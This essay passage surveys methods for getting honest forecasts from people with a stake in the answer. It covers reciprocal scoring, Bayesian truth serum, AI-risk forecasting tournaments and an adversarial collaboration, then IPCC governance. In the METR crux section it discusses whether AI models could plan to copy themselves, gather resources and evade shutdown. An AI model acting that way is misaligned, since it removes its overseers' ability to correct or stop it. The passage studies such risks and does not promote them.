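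That formula does not include the true answer, so the method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who gives a different answer loses. But suppose one of the three always does the modelling, and the other two know that someone will. If everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it too.

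### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions with answers due at the end of the month, including the price of oil, Covid-19 vaccinations in India and the temperature in Central Park. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In another, they went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the control group, they went to five people drawn at random.

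Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes. The median participant's error was 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average error with reciprocal scoring and 0.53 below it with outcome scoring. The control group's median error was 0.34 below its average because a few very bad forecasts had pulled the average up. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring but beat the control group. Prizes for the top five can encourage people to gamble on extreme answers, as Sempere and Lawsen showed for other contests, but both scored groups had that incentive.

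This is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts than it may seem. The superforecasters were competing for prizes that depended on real outcomes, so participants in the reciprocal group were trying to match people who were trying to be right. Nobody can offer such prizes for extinction forecasts. The experiment also didn't include anyone with a stake in the answers.

The other test, in August 2020, used two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters. Over two weeks they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, first without any new policy and then under each of 13 options, such as a national mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody would observe most of these outcomes, because they depended on policies the government might not adopt. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some of the rankings fit later research,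 such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The two teams agreed, but their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 before October. The forecasters had no obvious motive to understate the deaths, so this looks like a shared error, which reciprocal scoring does not penalise. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

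### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a method that also scores people against each other, but without rewarding them for agreeing with the majority. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Predictions score better the closer they are to the actual shares. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted. If 30% say yes when the typical prediction was 20%, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), about −0.13.

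This rule rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A scientist who has fudged data will usually think fudging is more common than an honest colleague does, and will therefore expect the collective prediction to be too low. That scientist will see "yes" as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, though there can be others. It assumes that there are many respondents and that they would all draw the same conclusions from the same experience.

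Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on people with something to hide. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), they surveyed about 2,000 academic psychologists on whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. The researchers promised to give money to charity, and told some participants that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they already had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. The difference was small for several milder practices.

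The increases suggest that the incentive made people more candid, although nobody could check the admissions. The survey was anonymous, however, so the psychologists risked little by admitting anything. An engineer with shares in an AI developer may risk losing much more by answering honestly than a charitable donation is worth.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock run the Forecasting Research Institute, which used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

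The organisers scored forecasts for dates up to 2030 against outcomes. For later dates, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments. Participants therefore earned nothing directly for their own estimates for 2100. They could state unusual views without losing money, but they had no direct financial reason to get those estimates right.

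The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. About 30 AI experts answered these questions.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
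| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The teams that expected little risk of extinction stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places who pose no threat to an AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute later ran a smaller study in which sceptics and concerned forecasters looked for the source of their disagreement. One superforecaster thought that the tournament had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

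Participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If skill at predicting others' views is a sign of good judgement, this favours the low estimates. But superforecasters led on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views; they and the experts predicted experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known each other's views.

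The figures also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, their median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

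The quadratic penalty makes this worse because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a forecaster believes a risk is 1%, reporting 0.01% raises their expected penalty by only about 1/2,400 as much as reporting 50% would. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic penalty instead, equal to −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule the fraction is about 1/18, and a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. This helps with disasters that leave survivors, but not with extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast.

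### How the early forecasts turned out

The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to have known outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

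The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, despite the experts' advantage on some of them. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Superforecasters may have given such low estimates of extinction partly because they expected slow progress in AI. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but the risk of extinction at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. On these figures, assuming fast progress narrows the gap between the two groups from a factor of about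 nine to a factor of six, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

Accuracy on the early questions does not show whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between this accuracy and views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This also weakens the case for choosing panel members by their record. A good record on questions about the next three years is evidence of skill, but so far people who fear extinction have been about as accurate as people who don't.

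### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, to track how their views change (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In summer 2025, 38% of the experts thought AI's effect by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. When the same people answered again in spring 2026, 53% thought so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect by about twice as much as the experts did.

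The panel may still be underestimating the pace. The spring survey asked for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

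Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on that pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with medians of 62% and 70% respectively.

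Some of the panel's questions are about opinions, such as when more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Such predictions are easy to misread. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to call progress rapid does not necessarily think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, because they may expect those panellists to be mistaken. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, describe an error of this kind. The institute revised both the post and its report.

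### When everyone leans the same way

Reciprocal scoring can restrain one forecaster who has a stake, but not a group whose members all have the same stake. Karger and colleagues defend the method with a mathematical model in which each forecaster has noisy but unbiased evidence. Forecasters lose *α* times the squared distance between their forecast and the truth, because they care about being right, plus *π* times its squared distance from the average forecast, because of the prize. They then do best by reporting what their evidence suggests.

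Now suppose each forecaster also gains *λ* for every percentage point they add to their own forecast. If only one of them has this stake, that person exaggerates by *λ*/(2(*α* + *π*)) points, so a larger prize reduces the exaggeration. If they all have it and expect each other to act on it, everyone exaggerates by *λ*/(2*α*) points. The prize then makes no difference, because a forecaster who exaggerates as much as everyone else stays just as close to the average. If *α* is $1, *π* is $9 and *λ* is $20, a lone forecaster exaggerates by one point and each member of the group by ten. Raising *π* to $90 cuts the lone forecaster's exaggeration to about 0.1 points but leaves the group's at ten.

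Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other also fails to penalize sincere bias. If the AI experts had predicted only each other, they could have scored well with a figure near 3% for extinction, and superforecasters with one near 0.4%, even though at least one group would have been wrong. The groups also differed in their social ties, with about 42% of the tournament's experts having attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Background material for the question on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. A published figure like that is an obvious guess for people paid to predict what others will say, whether or not anyone believes it.

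Reciprocal scoring also penalises people for using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss such information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for an AI developer's confidential test results, which an outsider may have no chance of finding. An insider who knew of an alarming result would then score better by ignoring it.

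Friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. The proposed defences are anonymity, monitoring and more teams. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander wasn't sure these would stop a dedicated cheater, but guessed that people could in theory cheat in any tournament and that tournaments usually "muddle through anyway".

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues call such scores an imperfect "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. They would pair each long-term question with a prediction of the other team's answer and check whether forecasts are logically consistent. Their main defence against a shared bias is to choose forecasters who have been accurate on many subjects, so that nobody has reason to expect the others to be biased. This defence is reasonable when only a few careless or partisan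 people are biased, but it is less convincing for AI risk, where the tournament's most accurate forecasters held no consistent view.

They also discuss people who exaggerate on purpose because they consider underestimating extinction risk the worse mistake. They propose keeping the scoring neutral and letting policymakers decide how much weight to give small chances of disaster. They argue that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. This separates the estimate from the decision, but a forecaster who wants to influence the decision still has a motive to exaggerate.

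AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that the next task is to test them on less conventional ones. They would be cheap to use on a panel, but reciprocal scoring would be a poor test of them. Two copies of the same model could predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly while sharing every mistake, and models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts.

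## An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI almost as much as before. An *adversarial collaboration* is a study that people who disagree design together, after settling what evidence would count against each side. Holloway (2025) writes in *Using Adversarial Collaboration Research Theory to Advance Teamwork and Innovation* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the approach in the late 1990s.

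Scientists who dispute a finding usually run rival experiments, and each side can choose a design that favours its own theory. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) proposed rules to prevent this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The two sides agree on an experiment and say beforehand which results would change their minds. A neutral arbiter records their predictions so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards. The arbiter also controls the data and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating, so an interested party can't easily bury a result.

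Kahneman later used the method on one of his own findings. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data and largely resolved the dispute in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income among the rest.

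Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### Two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. Because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, it asked the two sides to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, released in March 2024 and published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

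They recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 members of the concerned group were researchers whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved these researchers. Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week, so their pay didn't depend on their answers. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

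Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group, so the dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

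Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Pairs from opposite camps held video calls every two weeks in which each person had to summarise the other's view. In a final survey, each group described the other's arguments much as that group described them itself. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right.

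### Measuring a crux

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 37 questions. All but one had answers due by about 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they forecast the probability of a yes and what their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be after a yes. The organisers then calculated what that estimate would have to be after a no.

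Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, the amount a person expects to learn from the answer. Let *p* be the person's present estimate of catastrophe, *c* the chance of a yes, and *y* and *n* the estimates after a yes and after a no. The value is

*c* × *D*(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*n*, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

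*D* measures how much someone who now believes *q* would expect to reduce their logarithmic penalty by reporting *q* instead of the old estimate *p*. The researchers express the result as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### The METR question

The crux most likely to bring the camps closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

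For the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

For Yael, the question has about 1.35% of the maximum value of information. A yes would widen the gap between the two to 30.3 points, but both think a no is more likely, and that would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement that the researchers used for their ranking, the reduction is 5.35%.

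Most of that convergence would come from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing happened. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but that sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

People in the same camp also disagreed about what a "yes" answer would mean. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators can detect dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic objected that a model might have all three abilities "only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the website LessWrong found the definitions confusing and thought one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others. An interested party could exploit such ambiguity to dispute an unwelcome answer.

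One crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including Millennium Prize problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. This seems to have happened already, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI appeared in November 2026. The median sceptic had given such an event a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. A formal yes requires a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to agree that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution. By the participants' own forecasts, though, a yes should hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the concerned group's was 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no.

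### A thousand years

The two camps' forecasts were much closer when the questions covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The organisers asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
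| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up because each is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

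This agreement is weaker than it looks from the totals. A sceptic could reach 30% mainly by expecting widespread misery in the 2700s, which would call for different policies from extinction in the 2040s. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a track record of accurate forecasts so far ahead.

### Small numbers and chosen participants

With 11 people in each group, one unusual participant can change the ranking of the cruxes. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original members, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The concerned group's top few cruxes usually stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the order of most cruxes was largely due to chance.

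Rosenberg and colleagues say they kept the study small to get more time from each person. Critics of the tournament had complained that participants hardly engaged with each other and that few of the experts could make a strong case for AI risk. The organisers therefore chose people worried about the risk who could argue well, and gave them moderators and far more time. These choices answer the complaints well and make the lack of convergence more informative.

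The organisers picked participants because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence of how opinion is spread among AI researchers. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of professional training or of years spent among people who share a view.

### Conditional trees

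*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion project that looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, one at a time. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and then named events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event had happened. Linking the events produces a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how the estimate would change if one event happened and then another.

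The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts on them. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews had on average about nine times the value of information of the popular ones. The advantage was similar for later dates but not statistically significant. The best question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

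The popular questions were a weak comparison, because people on those websites choose whatever questions interest them, and nobody had selected these for their bearing on extinction. There were also only eight raters. Still, the result suggests that asking experts what would change their minds yields more useful questions than picking the ones that attract the most forecasts.

Adversarial collaboration takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examines whether such models could organise information, structure the debate and propose experiments in a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. In a dispute about AI risk, however, the organisers would be relying on an interested party's product.

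### Sincere outlooks and fixed positions

An adversarial collaboration makes it harder to hold a position without saying what would change it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that debates about AI policy rest on implicit forecasts and that people rarely state their starting point. In the 2023 study, all participants had to give numerical estimates for a shared list of questions. A developer that gave the same risk estimate for every possible test result would struggle to claim that its estimate depended on evidence.

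But a participant who doesn't change their estimate may be sincere. One question asked whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said such a change wouldn't affect their own estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to follow. Someone with a financial reason never to change their estimate could have given the same forecast and explanation.

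Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post replied that this is a general outlook only if the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects, and that a group that trusts them only about AI may be protecting an idea it is attached to. The researchers would like to see whether the difference appears in other debates. This test would be useful, but it would not catch an interested party that knew its purpose.

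A party can also appear open-minded by promising to change its estimate after an event that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.1% and says it would raise this to 50% after some event, but gives the event a 1 in 10,000 chance. That crux would score about 3.5% of the maximum value of information, three times the median score of the sceptics' best crux. Requiring every crux to be at least 10% likely would prevent this. The developer could then promise to raise its estimate to 1% at most, because a 10% chance of anything higher would put its present estimate above 0.1%.

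Some cruxes are partly under a group's own control. Of the cruxes that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence. But a group that wanted to hold its position could keep the answer at "no" if its members refused to change their minds.

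A conditional forecast doesn't bind anyone either. In 2030 the organisers can check whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, but a failure to do so won't prove bad faith. One question was about AI causing two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe following such disasters was 37% in a ten-minute forecast and 17% when participants spent an hour on the question.

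Another reader of the forum post argued that the two camps had different incentives. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That difference is a reason to look harder at the concerned group's arguments, but it doesn't show that anyone misreported. The study didn't test the method on a party with a large financial stake, such as an AI developer.

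The choice of judges could matter more in a dispute with money at stake. Open Philanthropy had funded the study and helped to choose the concerned group, and its own researchers, half of them from its global health work, were to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The concerned group would choose the experts to judge whether someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Only the question on US regulation came close to having Kahneman's neutral arbiter, because a panel of forecasters drawn equally from both camps' recommendations would settle any ambiguity.

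## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives interested parties a formal role in producing a risk assessment. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988 to assess what researchers know about climate change. Volunteer scientists write the reports, but governments approve the outlines, comment on drafts and negotiate the wording of the summaries. Some of these governments depend on oil exports and others represent islands that the sea may cover. Almost all would bear some of the cost of cutting emissions. International panels on AI have borrowed from this model.

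Each assessment cycle takes six or seven years and produces separate reports from three working groups, one on the physical science, one on the impacts of climate change, and one on mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions.

### From outline to final draft

Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting of experts and officials drafts a report's outline. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget. A government can bias the report at this stage by keeping a subject out. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly account of the process, notes that governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. The outline still leaves authors considerable freedom in how they treat each topic.

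Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the leaders of each working group choose among them. The rules call for a range of views and regions, and the leaders can add experts whom nobody nominated. But governments also elect the leaders. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body of national science academies, found that the panel had no formal criteria for choosing authors. Scientists from developing countries told the reviewers that their governments sometimes put politics ahead of qualifications. In each working group, one co-chair's country pays for the support office. By 2010 only rich countries had been willing to do this, and the co-chair from the paying country usually has an especially strong voice.

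Experts then review a first draft, normally for eight weeks, and experts and governments review a second. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments. Drafts of the 2007 reports attracted 90,000 comments, and some people told the InterAcademy Council that campaigners could organise to swamp the authors with comments. The main safeguard is that the IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can look for bias.

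The lead authors have the final say on their chapters, which protects the text from governments but not from the authors' leanings. One witness told the InterAcademy Council that authors do not always cite views they disagree with. Review editors could correct this, but the co-chairs who oversee the writing help select those editors.

Governments accept the chapters without debating them line by line, and the authors remain responsible for the content. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes only to bring a chapter into line with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. So a government that wins a change to the summary may indirectly change the chapter too.

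### Line-by-line approval

Governments influence the summary for policymakers more than any other part of a report, and it is the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Under *line-by-line approval*, delegates must agree to every sentence. The session lasts several days and commonly ends with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and delegates who can cope with little sleep.

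Approval by consensus makes it easier to remove a sentence than to add one, because a new sentence needs everyone's consent. If 100 delegations each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a given sentence, it would be approved only 37% of the time. In practice, delegates usually bargain over wording instead of refusing outright, but one determined opponent may still be enough to get a sentence deleted.

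The scientists can reject any change that contradicts the chapters. This protects well against false statements but poorly against omissions, because leaving something out may not contradict them. The InterAcademy Council also suggested that governments' different agendas might cancel each other out. That works when one side wants a number higher and the other wants it lower, but not for deletions, since two opposed governments can each remove the sentence they dislike.

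This happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of a report on mitigation. They removed figures from the draft that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising quickly in middle-income countries. Governments were then negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and such groupings could affect who would have to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had also deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject. He wrote that in some cases one or two countries had been enough to get a sentence removed.

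Not every author saw this simply as censorship. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued in *Science* that how data is presented has political implications, so the authors' choice of groups was not neutral either. The removed material also stayed in the underlying report, where anyone could read it. Still, delegates judged text by its effect on their negotiating positions, which is strategic manipulation even when every remaining sentence is true.

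### Likely and very likely

The IPCC uses fixed terms for probabilities so that authors can't hide behind vague words and governments can't reinterpret them later. For the 2007 reports, the main terms for how likely an outcome is were:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
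| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

A separate scale expressed confidence that a finding was correct. "High confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10, and "very high confidence" at least 9 in 10. A third scale described the amount of evidence and how far experts agreed, without giving a probability. Each working group used the scales differently, and the InterAcademy Council questioned the need for both numerical scales. For example, one could have very high confidence that two dice are extremely unlikely to show a double six, but it would be simpler to say that a double six is extremely unlikely.

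The likelihood terms overlap, so a cautious author or a reluctant government can replace a stronger term with a weaker one without making the sentence false. For example, an outcome with a probability of 95% is "very likely", but it is also "likely", a term that covers any probability above 66%.

Authors can also make a claim look better supported than it is by making it vaguer. Hardly anyone could refute the statement that climate change will affect harvests in some regions, so an author can safely give it high confidence. The InterAcademy Council found many vague or poorly supported statements in the 2007 summary on impacts, some with "high confidence" despite little evidence. It recommended using numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. Guidance for the next assessment kept numbers for likelihood but had authors express confidence only in words, based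 on the evidence and the level of agreement.

### An oil company and the panel's chair

Interested parties can also influence an assessment by choosing who runs it. On 6 February 2001 Randy Randol, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil, faxed the White House a memo asking whether the United States could replace the panel's chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson. According to Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, Randol also objected to officials left over from the Clinton administration and proposed Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two scientists sceptical of warnings about climate change, for posts managing American participation.

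The following year the United States declined to renominate Watson. On 19 April 2002 governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, by 76 votes to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). The Natural Resources Defense Council, the campaign group that had released the memo, attributed the result to ExxonMobil and the Bush administration in *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist*.

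The memo proves that ExxonMobil wanted Watson gone, but it is weaker evidence of why he lost. Most industrialised countries backed him, while Japan and developing countries joined the United States in supporting Pachauri. Delegates told Physics Today that Washington wanted better relations with India and to be seen supporting developing countries. They said its most important reason was that the panel would have less influence in US politics if its chair wasn't American. Acting on that last motive is also an attempt to weaken the assessment, even if the idea didn't come from ExxonMobil.

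If the aim was to get a milder report, it failed. Soon after his election, Pachauri said the world needed to go far beyond the cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time. The 2001 report had said human emissions were "likely" to have caused most of the recent warming, and the 2007 report, produced under his leadership, changed this to "very likely". The chair doesn't write the chapters, so an outsider who wanted to change their content would have had to influence hundreds of authors.

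### The Himalayan glaciers

The panel's best-known error exaggerated a danger. In the 2007 report on impacts, the chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, not a peer-reviewed study.

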